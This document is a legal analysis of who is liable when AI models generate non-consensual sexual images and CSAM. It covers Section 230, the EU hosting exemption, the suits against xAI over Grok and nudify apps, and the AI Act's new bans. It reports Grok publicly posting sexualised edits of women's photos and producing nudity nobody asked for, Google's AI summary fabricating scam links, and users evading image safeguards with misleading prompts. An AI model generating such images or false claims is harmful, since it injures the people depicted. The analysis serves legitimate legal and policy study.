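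Courts have been more willing to protect platforms that use AI to moderate content. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), another northern California ruling, the court found no authority for the idea that a platform loses Section 230 protection by using generative AI to moderate posts. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's advice to platforms, compares *Ryan* with *Forrest* and *Bouck* and distinguishes using AI to organise or remove users' posts from using it to rewrite or add to them. But the boundary is also moving for recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok for its algorithm's recommendation of a dangerous challenge video to a child.

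Even a company with a good Section 230 argument may now have to spend longer in litigation. In a July 2026 article on Section 230 and generative AI, lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson observe that courts have become more reluctant to apply the statute at the dismissal stage. In August the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not make a company immune from being sued. Mike Masnick objects strongly in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) because he thinks the statute's main benefit was ending weak cases early. A case that survives dismissal can give claimants access to the company's internal records, including evidence of what its staff knew about misuse of the model.

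### Why no court has settled the question for chatbots

In August 2026, Crowell & Moring still described generative output as an issue of first impression, meaning no court had settled it. Ten days earlier, a judge had refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false statements by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Suits against xAI over Grok, including a proposed class action in California, are also pending, but none has produced a ruling on whether Section 230 covers Grok's images.

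Some defendants have not raised the law on intermediaries as a defence. According to Fortune (2025), Character.AI, a chatbot company that faced a product liability suit in Florida, did not rely on it. In 2025 the judge allowed the case to go ahead on the basis that the chatbot application was a product.

Companies may also hesitate to invoke Section 230 because it requires them to say that the output is somebody else's speech, which conflicts with a First Amendment claim that the output is their own protected expression. In a second alert, Crowell & Moring warns that a feature that adds to users' content could lose both protections.

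xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law against nudification tools shows the difficulty from both sides. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes xAI's description of Grok Imagine's output as "images and videos that users create". The state seizes on this to argue that xAI supplies a tool and has no speech of its own to defend. It supports the point with *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, in which the Ninth Circuit treated a website's features as neutral tools and applied Section 230. The same description could therefore help xAI against victims who sue over the images. A court could avoid that result by holding that a tool may be regulated for what it can do, while its owner remains a co-creator of what it makes.

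### The arguments for and against protection

Former Representative Chris Cox and Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, have both suggested that it does not protect generative AI. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* quotes Cox's reasoning that a service is protected only if it did not contribute to creating the content, and that ChatGPT does create it. Justice Gorsuch made a similar remark during the 2023 oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. None of these statements binds a court. Judges give little weight to what legislators say about a statute decades after passing it, remarks at oral argument are not rulings, and the justices decided *Gonzalez* without interpreting Section 230.

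The argument from the text is stronger. *Sorry Sydney*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues that a language model transforms its training data so thoroughly that its maker can't sensibly be called a mere publisher of that data. At most, it argues, the people who wrote the training material, the company and the user are co-creators, and a co-creator has no protection. It adds that a company can't excuse a false statement by saying the model learned it online, just as a person who made a video repeating a libel from YouTube couldn't. A February 2026 piece in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, answers the related claim that models only rearrange existing words. People do this too, as the law professor Eugene Volokh has pointed out, and the law holds them responsible for the libels they compose.

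Miers argued the opposite in her 2023 essay, saying that Section 230 does cover ChatGPT. She compared ChatGPT to the empty box on Roommates.com, because it produces nothing until a user types something and does not encourage unlawful requests. She also relied on *O'Kroley*, which concerned a Google search snippet, and on rulings that protected Google when autocomplete suggested damaging search terms. The comparisons with the box and the snippet are weak because the box displayed exactly what the user typed and the snippet came from an existing page, whereas a model can return a sentence or picture that no user or website supplied. Autocomplete is closer, but the courts protected it on the reasoning that its suggestions showed which words other people had already connected. Miers, now a law professor, has since told *Reason* that AI providers are at least partial creators and so fall outside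 Section 230. She would prefer a new immunity designed for generative AI.

Her policy argument does not depend on the comparison with search engines. She warned that users could provoke a model into unlawful answers and then sue, and that independent developers could not afford the litigation. Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, thinks Section 230 does not cover language models but wants Congress to extend it, partly because Google and Microsoft can bear legal costs that a start-up cannot. Public Knowledge replies that a small restaurant also finds a food poisoning suit harder to afford than a national chain does, yet nobody proposes to excuse the restaurant. That reply is persuasive for injuries that a developer could have prevented at reasonable cost, but less so for weak suits, which cost money even when the developer wins. In either case, the expense to small firms is a reason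 for Congress to change the law and does not show that the present statute protects them.

A 2023 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have removed Section 230 protection from claims involving generative AI, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill covered claims against companies that provide generative AI and any claim that involved a service's use of it. Under that wording, a social network could have lost its protection for using a model to moderate posts, which the court protected in *Ryan*.

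The present rule may also discourage safety work. In the Stanford HAI article, Henderson observes that the more a company trains a model to follow the company's preferences, the harder it is to present the output as other people's material. A developer that did nothing to steer its model would then have a stronger Section 230 argument. This problem is probably small for image generators, because their makers have a weak claim to protection anyway and can use their safeguards as evidence of reasonable care.

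### Users who defeat safeguards, and tools built to undress people

The neutral-tool argument is strongest when a company has trained its image model to refuse sexual pictures of real people and a determined user gets past the refusals, because the company neither encouraged the picture nor designed its service to produce it. Miers says it is hard to justify holding a company liable in such a case. But Section 230 has no exception for careful co-creators, and under Seeborg's reasoning in *Bouck* the new material would still be the company's creation even though the user prompted it. The company may do better to set Section 230 aside and argue that it took reasonable care, or that the user's tampering was the real cause of the harm.

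Such a defence also depends on whether the user actually got around any safeguards. xAI says its users did, but on a motion to dismiss a judge would normally have to accept the claimant's version of the facts.

Nudify apps are a much easier case, because both sides of the debate lead to the conclusion that the law does not protect the operator. An operator that builds and advertises a service for undressing people has designed the unlawful element into it, as Roommates.com did with its questions. Miers's 2023 argument covered services that do not encourage unlawful requests, and nudify apps do encourage them. The operator could argue that some customers upload pictures of themselves or have permission, but the Minnesota Attorney General cites evidence from RAINN, an organisation that works against sexual violence, which includes a study in which fewer than half of nudify apps asked about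 consent.

The app's suppliers are in a better position. A cloud company that stores the operator's files, or a social network that carries the finished picture, can say that somebody else created the content, and it generally keeps its Section 230 protection even after receiving a complaint. This is true even if a model generated the picture, as long as the network did not run the model. X cannot make this argument as easily about pictures that the Grok account posted, since a company in the same group generated and published them.

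### Crimes, and claims that fail without Section 230

Section 230 has an exception for federal criminal law. The exception names the chapters of the criminal code on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children, which contain sections 1466A and 2252A, and also covers every other federal criminal statute. Section 230 therefore protects companies mainly against private claimants and the states. Courts have generally refused to apply the exception to civil suits that victims bring under the same criminal statutes. Section 230 also overrides state laws that conflict with it, so a company may be able to use it as a defence against a state prosecution.

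Federal prosecutors still have to prove the defendant's state of mind, which is difficult when only software has processed the image. Seeborg touched on this in *Bouck* when Meta said that an automated system had reviewed the advertisements, replying that Meta had chosen to use software and could not then claim that it "had no idea what was going on". Goldman's blog criticises him for passing too quickly over when a company knows what its software has processed. Seeborg's remark concerned a civil claim for aiding fraud, and a criminal court would probably want evidence that particular employees knew or had deliberately avoided finding out.

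In a civil case, too, a claimant who defeats a Section 230 defence must still win the underlying claim. Roommates.com eventually won because the Ninth Circuit held in 2012 that the housing law did not apply to people choosing whom to live with. In 2023 a radio host sued OpenAI over a false accusation by ChatGPT, and in 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company under ordinary defamation law. Starbuck will have to prove that Google acted with "actual malice", meaning that it knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the possibility. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines an unusual way to prove this, using the chatbot's own alleged disclosures about Google as evidence against the company.

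Companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects what their models produce. This argument will help them more with text than with the images at issue here, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity or sexual images of real children. An adult suing over a fake nude of herself would still need a law that lets her sue, and would have to show that the company was at fault if that law requires it.

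### The European hosting exemption

The Digital Services Act shields intermediaries from liability in three situations. Article 4 covers services that only transmit information, such as internet access providers, Article 5 covers the temporary copies that make transmission more efficient, and Article 6 covers hosting. A company that generates images cannot use Article 4, which applies only if the provider neither selects nor modifies the information. Article 6 is the relevant exemption for such a company.

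Under the act, a host stores information provided by a user, at the user's request. It is not liable for illegal material if it has no actual knowledge of it. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has that knowledge or awareness, it keeps the exemption only if it acts quickly to remove the material or block access to it. Courts and authorities can still order an exempt host to end an infringement.

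A European host that ignores a valid complaint about an obviously illegal picture can lose its exemption, while an American service generally keeps its protection under Section 230. But the European exemption is wider in that it applies to criminal as well as civil liability, so a host that knew nothing of an image has a defence to prosecution over it. Losing the exemption does not in itself make a host guilty, which depends on national law or another EU law.

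Article 8 forbids European authorities to impose a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they store or to search actively for illegal activity. Without this rule, governments could make hosts screen every upload, and those hosts could then hardly claim ignorance of illegal material. Article 7 adds that a host does not lose its exemption from liability merely because it looks for illegal material voluntarily and in good faith.

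### Whether generating is hosting

A model's output does not fit the definition of hosting well. A photograph that someone uploads for editing is information provided by the user, and a service that stores it at the user's request may be hosting it, but the company's model creates the edited picture. The act's preamble says that the exemptions should not cover information that comes from the provider instead of the user, or protect a provider that goes beyond neutral, technical processing and gains knowledge of or control over the material.

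A company could argue that the user requested the picture, decided what it should show and then saved it to a personal library. That argument has some force for storage. A court might treat the company as a host for keeping the file, so that its liability would depend on what it knew and how quickly it acted. The same court might treat it as an ordinary defendant for producing the picture and apply national rules on fault and causation, without an exemption.

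A company that is not an intermediary for its own output also cannot rely on Article 8 to resist an order to check that output. A court could require the company to screen each image before delivery if the order was proportionate, but could not require a social network to screen every post. The difference is reasonable because a developer that runs its own model already handles each request and can refuse it.

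A German court has applied similar reasoning to generated text. The Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google because AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to Glyn Moody's July 2026 article for Techdirt, which draws on a report by The Decoder, the model had mixed up the publishers with other companies and generated claims of connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. Google did not respond adequately to the publishers' formal demand to stop.

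The court classified Google as a direct infringer because the summary was its own content, unlike a list of search results that points to other people's pages. Under German law, a person who makes an unlawful statement is responsible from the start, while someone who only helps to spread it usually becomes responsible only after a warning. A company that runs an image generator has a weaker defence than Google, which could point to the pages its summary cited. However, the injunction is provisional and comes from a single regional court in a case about companies' reputations, so other courts can decide differently.

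## Cases against users and developers

When a model generates an illegal image, prosecutors usually start with the user, who chose the person in it and wrote the request. The people in the images often sue the developer as well, because the user may be a teenager, a prisoner or unknown. xAI faces most of these suits. In July 2026 it filed its own suit, asking a court to make a Grok user bear the cost.

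### Proving a case against a user

Section 2252A(a)(7) of the federal criminal code covers altered images of real children. It prohibits knowingly distributing an adapted or modified picture of an identifiable minor in sexually explicit conduct, or knowingly producing one with intent to distribute it. The maximum sentence is 15 years. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a defendant under a closely related statute must know both that the material is sexual and that the person in it is a minor. Knowledge of age can be hard to prove against a stranger who downloads a file, but not against someone who started from a girl's school photograph.

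Generated images also leave evidence that photographs do not, because the user has to ask for them. Investigators found Steven Anderegg's written instructions to Stable Diffusion on his laptop, and prosecutors cited them to show that he had sought pictures of young children. Logs can also help a defendant when a model returns something worse than the request, because they show whether the user stopped there or asked for more. According to Rios's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), the first class action over Grok, Grok produced topless videos of Taylor Swift in August 2025 for a reporter who had not asked for nudity.

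Account records connect a request to a person through an email address, a payment or the IP address that identifies an internet connection. On a closed service the company holds these records, and the police depend on it to pass them on. A Wyoming woman suing xAI as Jane Doe 4 says that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images from a photograph taken when she was 11. xAI reported him to the CyberTipline, but her lawyers at Lieff Cabraser say that it sent only the original, innocent photograph, without the generated images or the IP address, and that it delayed investigators for weeks by failing to answer them. Police eventually arrested the stepfather. He killed himself two days later, according to the suit as reported in CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, so the evidence against him will not be tested in a criminal court.

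xAI gives a better account of its reporting. In its suit against the Grok user, which Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* quotes at length, the company says it made 73,604 reports to NCMEC in 2026, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. Several reports can concern one person, many suspects live outside the United States, and investigations take months, so the ratio is a poor measure of how many reports were useful. It does show that arrests have followed the company's reports, which is the strongest part of its claim to be helping the police.

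### The Take It Down Act's criminal offence

Where the child pornography statutes do not apply, as with a fake nude of an adult, prosecutors can use the TAKE IT DOWN Act against anyone who knowingly publishes an intimate image of an identifiable person through an online service. The act calls generated images "digital forgeries", meaning intimate images that are made or altered by software and that a reasonable person could not distinguish from real ones.

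Prosecutors must prove different facts depending on the age of the person shown. For an adult, they must prove that the person did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed in public what the image shows, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that publication either caused harm or was meant to. Harm includes psychological, financial and reputational harm. For a minor, consent is irrelevant, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse somebody sexually. The maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a digital forgery carries up to 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a minor.

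These elements exclude most of what Grok posted on X in January 2026. An image is intimate under the act only if it shows nudity, sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct, and an image altered to put a woman in a bikini usually shows none of these. Representative Maria Salazar said at the time that the law made it illegal to "make, share, OR keep these images up". That was too broad, because the act does not criminalize creating an image.

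A user of X could also argue that the company published the image, because its own Grok account posted each picture. That argument might fail, since federal law treats a person who wilfully causes someone else to commit a crime as if that person had committed it, but prosecutors would have to prove that the user intended a public post. They could consider charging the company as well, but would need to prove that somebody there knew what the account was publishing.

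### Cases between classmates

Many users who make fake nudes are children. In December 2024, prosecutors in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, charged two boys at a private school with making 347 fake images and videos of about 60 girls. In Louisiana, a school expelled a 13-year-old girl who had hit a boy she accused of sharing fake nudes of her, and the sheriff later charged two boys under a state law on AI-generated images.

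The evidence of knowledge is strong in these cases because the boys knew the girls and their ages, but remedies are harder to obtain. Juvenile courts handle most such defendants, usually in private and with the aim of rehabilitation, and a boy of 14 rarely has money to pay damages in a civil claim. Police may also fail to get the phones. A student at Westfield High School in New Jersey was 14 when a classmate allegedly used ClothOff, a nudify app, to turn her Instagram photographs into fake nudes. According to the complaint in her later suit against the app, neither the school nor the police established how widely the images had spread, and the local authorities brought no charges.

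The Tennessee case that led to the largest suit against xAI looks similar but may not involve a classmate. The *Class Action Complaint* (Martin, Chalos, Sugar and colleagues, 2026) describes the perpetrator only as a person known to one of the girls, who had gained her trust and obtained photographs from her. In December 2025, an anonymous Instagram user warned her that the perpetrator had uploaded a folder of altered images to Discord, a chat service. The folder contained pictures of at least 18 other girls, many of whom she recognised from her school. Local police arrested him later that month. An investigator told her that he had also used her images in Telegram groups to barter for sexual material of other children.

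### xAI's suit against Terry Harwood

On 14 July 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old South Carolina man already charged with sexually exploiting minors, in a federal court in Texas. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes it as the first known case of an AI company suing a user over its own system's output. Riverfront Times' *Grok User Taken to Court for Creating CSAM* reports allegations that Harwood opened several accounts, wrote misleading prompts to get round the safeguards, and made sexual images of real adults and children. xAI wants damages and a permanent ban on his using Grok.

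The claim is for breach of contract. xAI's terms prohibit sexualising children and undressing real people. They also contain an indemnity clause requiring users to cover the company's losses and legal costs from claims over their use of the service. If a victim sued xAI over Harwood's images, xAI could use this clause to seek those costs from him. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* notes that the complaint opens with a screenshot of a January post by Musk saying that people who make illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as those who upload it.

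Even if xAI wins, the contract does not determine who is liable to the victims. Harwood's acceptance of xAI's terms did not waive the victims' claims against the company, and a court could hold both defendants liable. An indemnity only decides which of them ultimately pays, and xAI could recover no more than the user is able to pay. Texas courts also generally refuse to enforce an indemnity for a party's own negligence unless the contract expressly provides for it. The clause, as quoted in the complaint, covers all claims related to the user's conduct but does not mention xAI's negligence.

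Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, has long argued that users, rather than platforms, should be held responsible for illegal content, but he criticises the suit. He objects that xAI's complaint omits the company's part in promoting the feature, including Musk's delight at a picture of himself in a bikini. He also worries that the reasoning would let xAI sue over any breach of its terms, even if the user had not broken the law. He found no sign that Harwood's victims had sued xAI, so the indemnity has nothing to cover yet.

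xAI must also show that Harwood accepted the terms. In August 2026 a federal judge in California, ruling in a separate privacy suit, found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of them, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The Texas court does not have to follow that ruling, and Harwood's alleged use of several accounts and misleading prompts might show that he knew the rules. Against an ordinary user the point could be decisive.

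The company has also used its terms against an alleged victim. Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over sexual images that she says Grok made of her. xAI promptly sued her in Texas, claiming she broke a clause that requires users to bring their disputes there. According to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026), she asked the Texas court in April to dismiss xAI's suit, calling it "jurisdictional bullying". Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that xAI asked the court in August to keep the suit. Judge Reed O'Connor has both the Texas suit against St. Clair and Harwood's case.

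### The suits against developers

The main civil cases against developers and app operators are as follows.

| Filed | Claimants | Defendants | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | New Jersey student | ClothOff's operator | Her lawyers were still trying to deliver the court papers in January 2026 |
| January 2026 | Ashley St. Clair | xAI | xAI was pursuing its own suit against her in August |
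| 23 January 2026 | Adults and one person shown as a child, as a proposed class | xAI | Judge refused in September to pause or move the case |
| March 2026 | City of Baltimore | xAI | Complaint filed |
| 16 March 2026 | Three Tennessee teenagers, later joined by two others, as a proposed class | xAI, then also Stability AI | Amended complaint in July |
| 27 August 2026 | Survivor of child sexual abuse, as a proposed class | xAI | Complaint filed |
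| 23 November 2026 | Virginia and Oregon, in separate suits | SpaceX, X Corp. and related companies | Complaints filed |

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, but only after a judge agrees that the claims are similar enough. "Proposed" in the table means that no judge had yet done so.

#### The class action over sexualised images of women

The first plaintiff is a woman from South Carolina who posted a clothed photograph of herself on X on 2 January 2026. The next morning she found that the Grok account had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. Rios, her lawyer, says X at first refused to remove it and did so on the third day, after more than 100 people had seen it. The picture carried no mark showing it was fake. She missed about five hours of work without pay while reporting it and explaining it to people she knew.

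The claims, mostly under ordinary state law, are that Grok is a defective product, that xAI was negligent, and that xAI used people's likenesses for commercial gain. Three more plaintiffs have joined, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Two are X users, one of them a man, who say Grok altered photographs they had posted. The other says her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a minor, and the images did not appear on X.

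xAI's early defence was about where and how the case should proceed. It wanted the plaintiffs to reveal their names, and a judge refused in July 2026, finding their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, as Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports. St. Clair's experience supports that finding. Fortune (2026) reports her saying that speaking out brought her more of the images.

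xAI next asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to move the case to Texas under X's terms. It argued that the three X users had twice clicked a "Got it" button on notices of the updated terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that the company had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen, and that the man had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to future changes. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog criticised *Bouck*, told KQED that choosing a district where X has no headquarters was a form of judge shopping. xAI also wanted the suit paused during related criminal proceedings.

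In September, Pitts refused xAI's requests to pause or transfer the suit, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. If he had granted the pause, a prosecution over one plaintiff's images could have delayed everyone else's claims. The decision keeps the suit in California but does not determine whether xAI is liable for any image.

#### The Tennessee teenagers and Stability AI

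The suit filed in March has a different legal basis because the plaintiffs were children when somebody altered their photographs. Martin and colleagues rely on section 2255 of the federal criminal code, known as Masha's Law, which lets people who were victims of a listed child exploitation offence as minors sue for actual damages or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees. They allege that xAI committed three such offences by knowingly producing the images for distribution, distributing them and possessing them.

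Police told one girl's mother that an app on the perpetrator's phone used xAI's technology. The lawyers allege that the app's operator bought access to Grok, and that the app sent the photographs to xAI's servers, where Grok altered them, and received the results back. If so, xAI handled the illegal files itself, even though its name never appeared on the screen. The lawyers plead parts of this account "on information and belief", which means they think those parts are true but cannot yet prove them. One announcement they cite, for a service that lets other companies build on Grok's image tools, dates from 28 January 2026, a month after the arrest. They will therefore need records showing how the app was connected in 2025.

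In July the plaintiffs amended the suit to add Jane Doe 4 and a plaintiff from Wisconsin, whose eighth-grade graduation photograph a classmate's adult relative allegedly altered with Grok. They also added Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. According to CyberScoop, the suit alleges that Stability released the first version knowing that its training data contained CSAM, strengthened the safeguards in version 2.0, and weakened them again when users complained. Neither company responded to CyberScoop's requests for comment.

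The claim against Stability requires at least one named plaintiff to connect her own images to an app built on Stable Diffusion, because a named plaintiff needs a claim of her own against each defendant. The March complaint instead traced the Tennessee images to Grok, and Jane Does 4 and 5 trace theirs to Grok too. Responsibility for the early versions of Stable Diffusion is also divided, since academic researchers developed the underlying method and another company, Runway, released the widely used version 1.5.

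The suit also includes a trafficking claim. Section 230 has an exception for some civil claims under the federal sex trafficking statute, which makes the claim useful if a judge finds that Section 230 otherwise applies. But the Ninth Circuit held in a 2022 case against Reddit that a website must itself knowingly participate in the trafficking for the exception to apply. A court may also doubt that generating a picture is a commercial sex act under the statute.

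#### The claim about training data

The survivor's suit of August 2026 makes the more serious allegation that xAI trains Grok on the model's own abusive output, and that Grok then generates more. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* summarises the claim, which is unproven. The plaintiff would need xAI's training records to prove it.

The claim is plausible. In 2024 X's default settings allowed the company to train Grok on people's interactions with it and the results, so some generated pictures could have entered the training data. That does not establish whether any of them were illegal or whether xAI filtered them out. If the plaintiff is right, her argument is stronger than the other claimants', because the company would have selected and copied the files for its own purposes after the user had finished with them. The user's responsibility for the original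 request would then be a much weaker defence.

#### Suits by governments

States and cities can sue without representing anyone in the pictures. Virginia and Oregon sued under their consumer protection laws, alleging that xAI and X falsely assured people that their services were safe. The Virginia Attorney General's office, in *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, presents the suit as a claim on behalf of the millions of Virginians with X accounts. SpaceX is a defendant because it absorbed xAI in February 2026. Baltimore similarly claimed in March that xAI had promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant, according to GigaLaw's *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law*.

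This approach avoids some difficulties of the private suits. A state does not have to identify who requested a particular image, because the alleged wrong is the company's own statements and business practices. The company would also have difficulty presenting its own promises as information supplied by users. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Virginia seeks $2,500 for every wilful violation, so the total can be large if each misled customer counts separately. The company responded publicly that people who try to make such material should be prosecuted.

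OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) quotes Virginia's allegation that xAI marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. The state also says that the company misled customers about safety. xAI could argue that these claims conflict, because customers who saw the marketing knew what Grok was for. The state could reply that xAI can offer nudity involving invented adults and still promise to protect real people, and that the company broke that promise.

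California began earlier but has taken less public action. The California Attorney General's office announced on 16 January that it had demanded an end to the creation and distribution of the images (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Barmann had seen no update on the office's investigation by late November. France is investigating possible crimes by the company as well as its users, and prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February.

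#### ClothOff and defendants abroad

The Westfield student's suit should be easier to win on the merits than any case against xAI. ClothOff's operator offered a service that undresses people in photographs, so it cannot plausibly claim that it didn't expect customers to use it that way. A Yale Law School clinic filed the suit for her in October 2025, asking the court to make the operator delete her images and stop offering the service.

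The defendant is a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, and the plaintiff's lawyers believe the people behind it live in Belarus. The lawyers must serve the company under international rules, persuade the New Jersey court that it has authority over the company, and then find assets to collect from. If nobody appears, the court can enter a default judgment, but a court in Belarus may not enforce it. The judgment may be more useful with American suppliers, who are likely to withdraw hosting or payment services when they see a court order. The operator could still move to other suppliers or open under a new name.

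### What a claimant against a developer must prove

#### Knowledge

Section 2255 applies only if someone has committed one of the listed crimes, though no conviction is necessary. The crimes that the Tennessee plaintiffs allege require knowledge. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), the federal appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states upheld an award of $150,000 to each of two girls whose stock photographs a lawyer had altered into sexual images. He had used the images only as exhibits in legal proceedings, to show how convincing a fake could be, but he clearly knew what they showed because he had made them himself.

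The question for xAI is whether knowing that some users will make illegal images amounts to knowing about the plaintiffs' images. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) favours the company, because the Supreme Court held that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the Islamic State used its service and failing to remove the group. But *Taamneh* concerned a different statute, and Twitter had not written the group's posts, whereas the plaintiffs can say that xAI's servers made and delivered the illegal pictures. They can also use the 73,604 reports that xAI cites as proof of diligence, which show that in 2026 it knew its service had a serious problem. The reports help the Tennessee teenagers less, because their images date from 2025.

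Courts have disagreed over whether section 2255 covers somebody who only helped another person commit the crime, which explains why Martin and colleagues accuse xAI of producing, distributing and possessing the images itself. They estimate that the class has at least thousands of members. If they succeed, damages at the fixed rate of $150,000 each would come to $150 million for every thousand members. The adults in the January suit cannot use section 2255. One of their claims is under California's right of publicity law, which provides for $750 or actual damages, whichever is greater.

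#### Defective design

A negligence claimant must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a product liability claimant must show that the product was defective. Neither has to prove that the company knew about a particular image. Under California law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. The second test usually depends on whether a safer design was practical.

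Rios has a good argument, since competitors already used the safeguards she describes. Developers can remove sexual images from training data, have outside testers look for weaknesses, refuse certain requests and check each picture before showing it. She says xAI either did not take these steps or did not take them properly. She also quotes Grok's published instructions, which prohibited child sexual abuse material (CSAM) but by default placed no restrictions on adult sexual content. If that version was running on X in January, xAI chose not to include a safeguard for adults. The ban on CSAM helps xAI in the Tennessee case, although a written instruction to a model is weak protection if nothing checks the output.

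Strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, applies to products, and a company may argue that a chatbot is a service. The Florida judge in the Character.AI case allowed that chatbot to be treated as a product, but the ruling does not bind California courts. The type of harm is another obstacle, because product liability developed mainly to compensate for physical injury and property damage, while most people in these images suffer distress, loss of privacy and damage to their reputations. The fact that the plaintiffs did not use the chatbot themselves is less of an obstacle, because California has allowed bystanders to sue over defective products since 1969.

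#### Causation

A developer can admit that its model produced the picture but argue that the user's crime caused the harm. Courts generally reject this defence if the crime was a foreseeable result of the defendant's carelessness. A company that advertises a mode for sexual images will struggle to argue that misuse of it was unforeseeable. The defence is stronger when the user is someone like Harwood, if he really did defeat working safeguards with misleading requests.

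The claimant must also show that better safeguards would have prevented the image of her from being generated. Rios asserts that each missing safeguard would have stopped the deepfakes. The evidence does not support a claim that strong, because every filter misses some requests, but even a simple filter would probably have blocked many plain requests to undress a stranger.

### The same photograph on a closed service and an open model

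Suppose someone uses a closed service with weak safeguards to turn a 16-year-old girl's holiday photograph into a sexually explicit image, then posts it in a group chat. The company's logs may identify the account and preserve the request, and police can obtain those records with a warrant. The girl can argue under section 2255 that the company's own servers produced, held and sent an illegal file. The main dispute would then be whether the company had the required knowledge. If she fails on that point, she can still argue that the service was negligently designed, using its competitors' safeguards as evidence. Little changes if the user went through an app that quietly sent the photograph to the same servers, provided she can prove the connection.

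Now suppose a stranger adapted an open model to make sexual images, and the user ran the adapted copy at home. The user has committed the same crime, but the evidence is on a private computer, and no developer will send a report to the CyberTipline. The developer never received the photograph or the finished image, so the section 2255 claim against it almost certainly fails. A design claim is possible, but the developer can argue that the stranger substantially changed the product after release. Martin and colleagues anticipated this defence in their case against xAI by pleading that nobody had substantially changed Grok, which they could not plead about an adapted version of Stable Diffusion.

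The girl's best answer would be that the developer foresaw the adaptation and had a safer version available. The allegations about Stable Diffusion 2.0 matter because a company that has already released a model with stronger safeguards cannot easily call them impractical. She would still have to prove which model made her image, and that the stranger could not have removed the safeguards. The stranger is a more obvious defendant, particularly if he trained the model on her photographs, but she may know only his username. She may be left with a claim against only the user, who could be another 16-year-old.

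## Laws that prohibit the tool

Legislators in Europe, Britain and several American states have begun to ban some of the AI systems that produce illegal images. In a suit or prosecution over an image, somebody has to trace it to the person or model that made it. Under a ban on the system, an authority can act against a nudify app without finding a victim, because it only has to show what the app is for or what it does. Such a ban is hard to write because it must cover the app but not an ordinary image model that somebody could misuse in the same way.

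### The European ban

Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, called the Grok episode a crucial opportunity to test whether existing European law could deal with such images. Lawmakers soon used *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to add two practices to the list of those prohibited by Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026.

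The first covers NCII. It concerns systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent to that particular use. The second concerns systems that produce CSAM as the 2011 directive defines it, which includes realistic images of children who do not exist. For both kinds of material, a company or person can break the ban by

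- supplying a system whose intended purpose is to make it,
- supplying a system that makes it as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification and without adequate safeguards, or
- using any system for the purpose of making it.

The AI Act defines intended purpose by the supplier's instructions, advertising and documentation. An operator might therefore call its undressing app a photo editor and deny that it was intended for nudes. The foreseeability rule would still apply to the app if ordinary requests produce nudes and nothing prevents this.

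The AI Act's ban on use applies only to a "deployer", which the act defines to exclude people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home therefore probably does not break the act, although he may commit a crime under national law.

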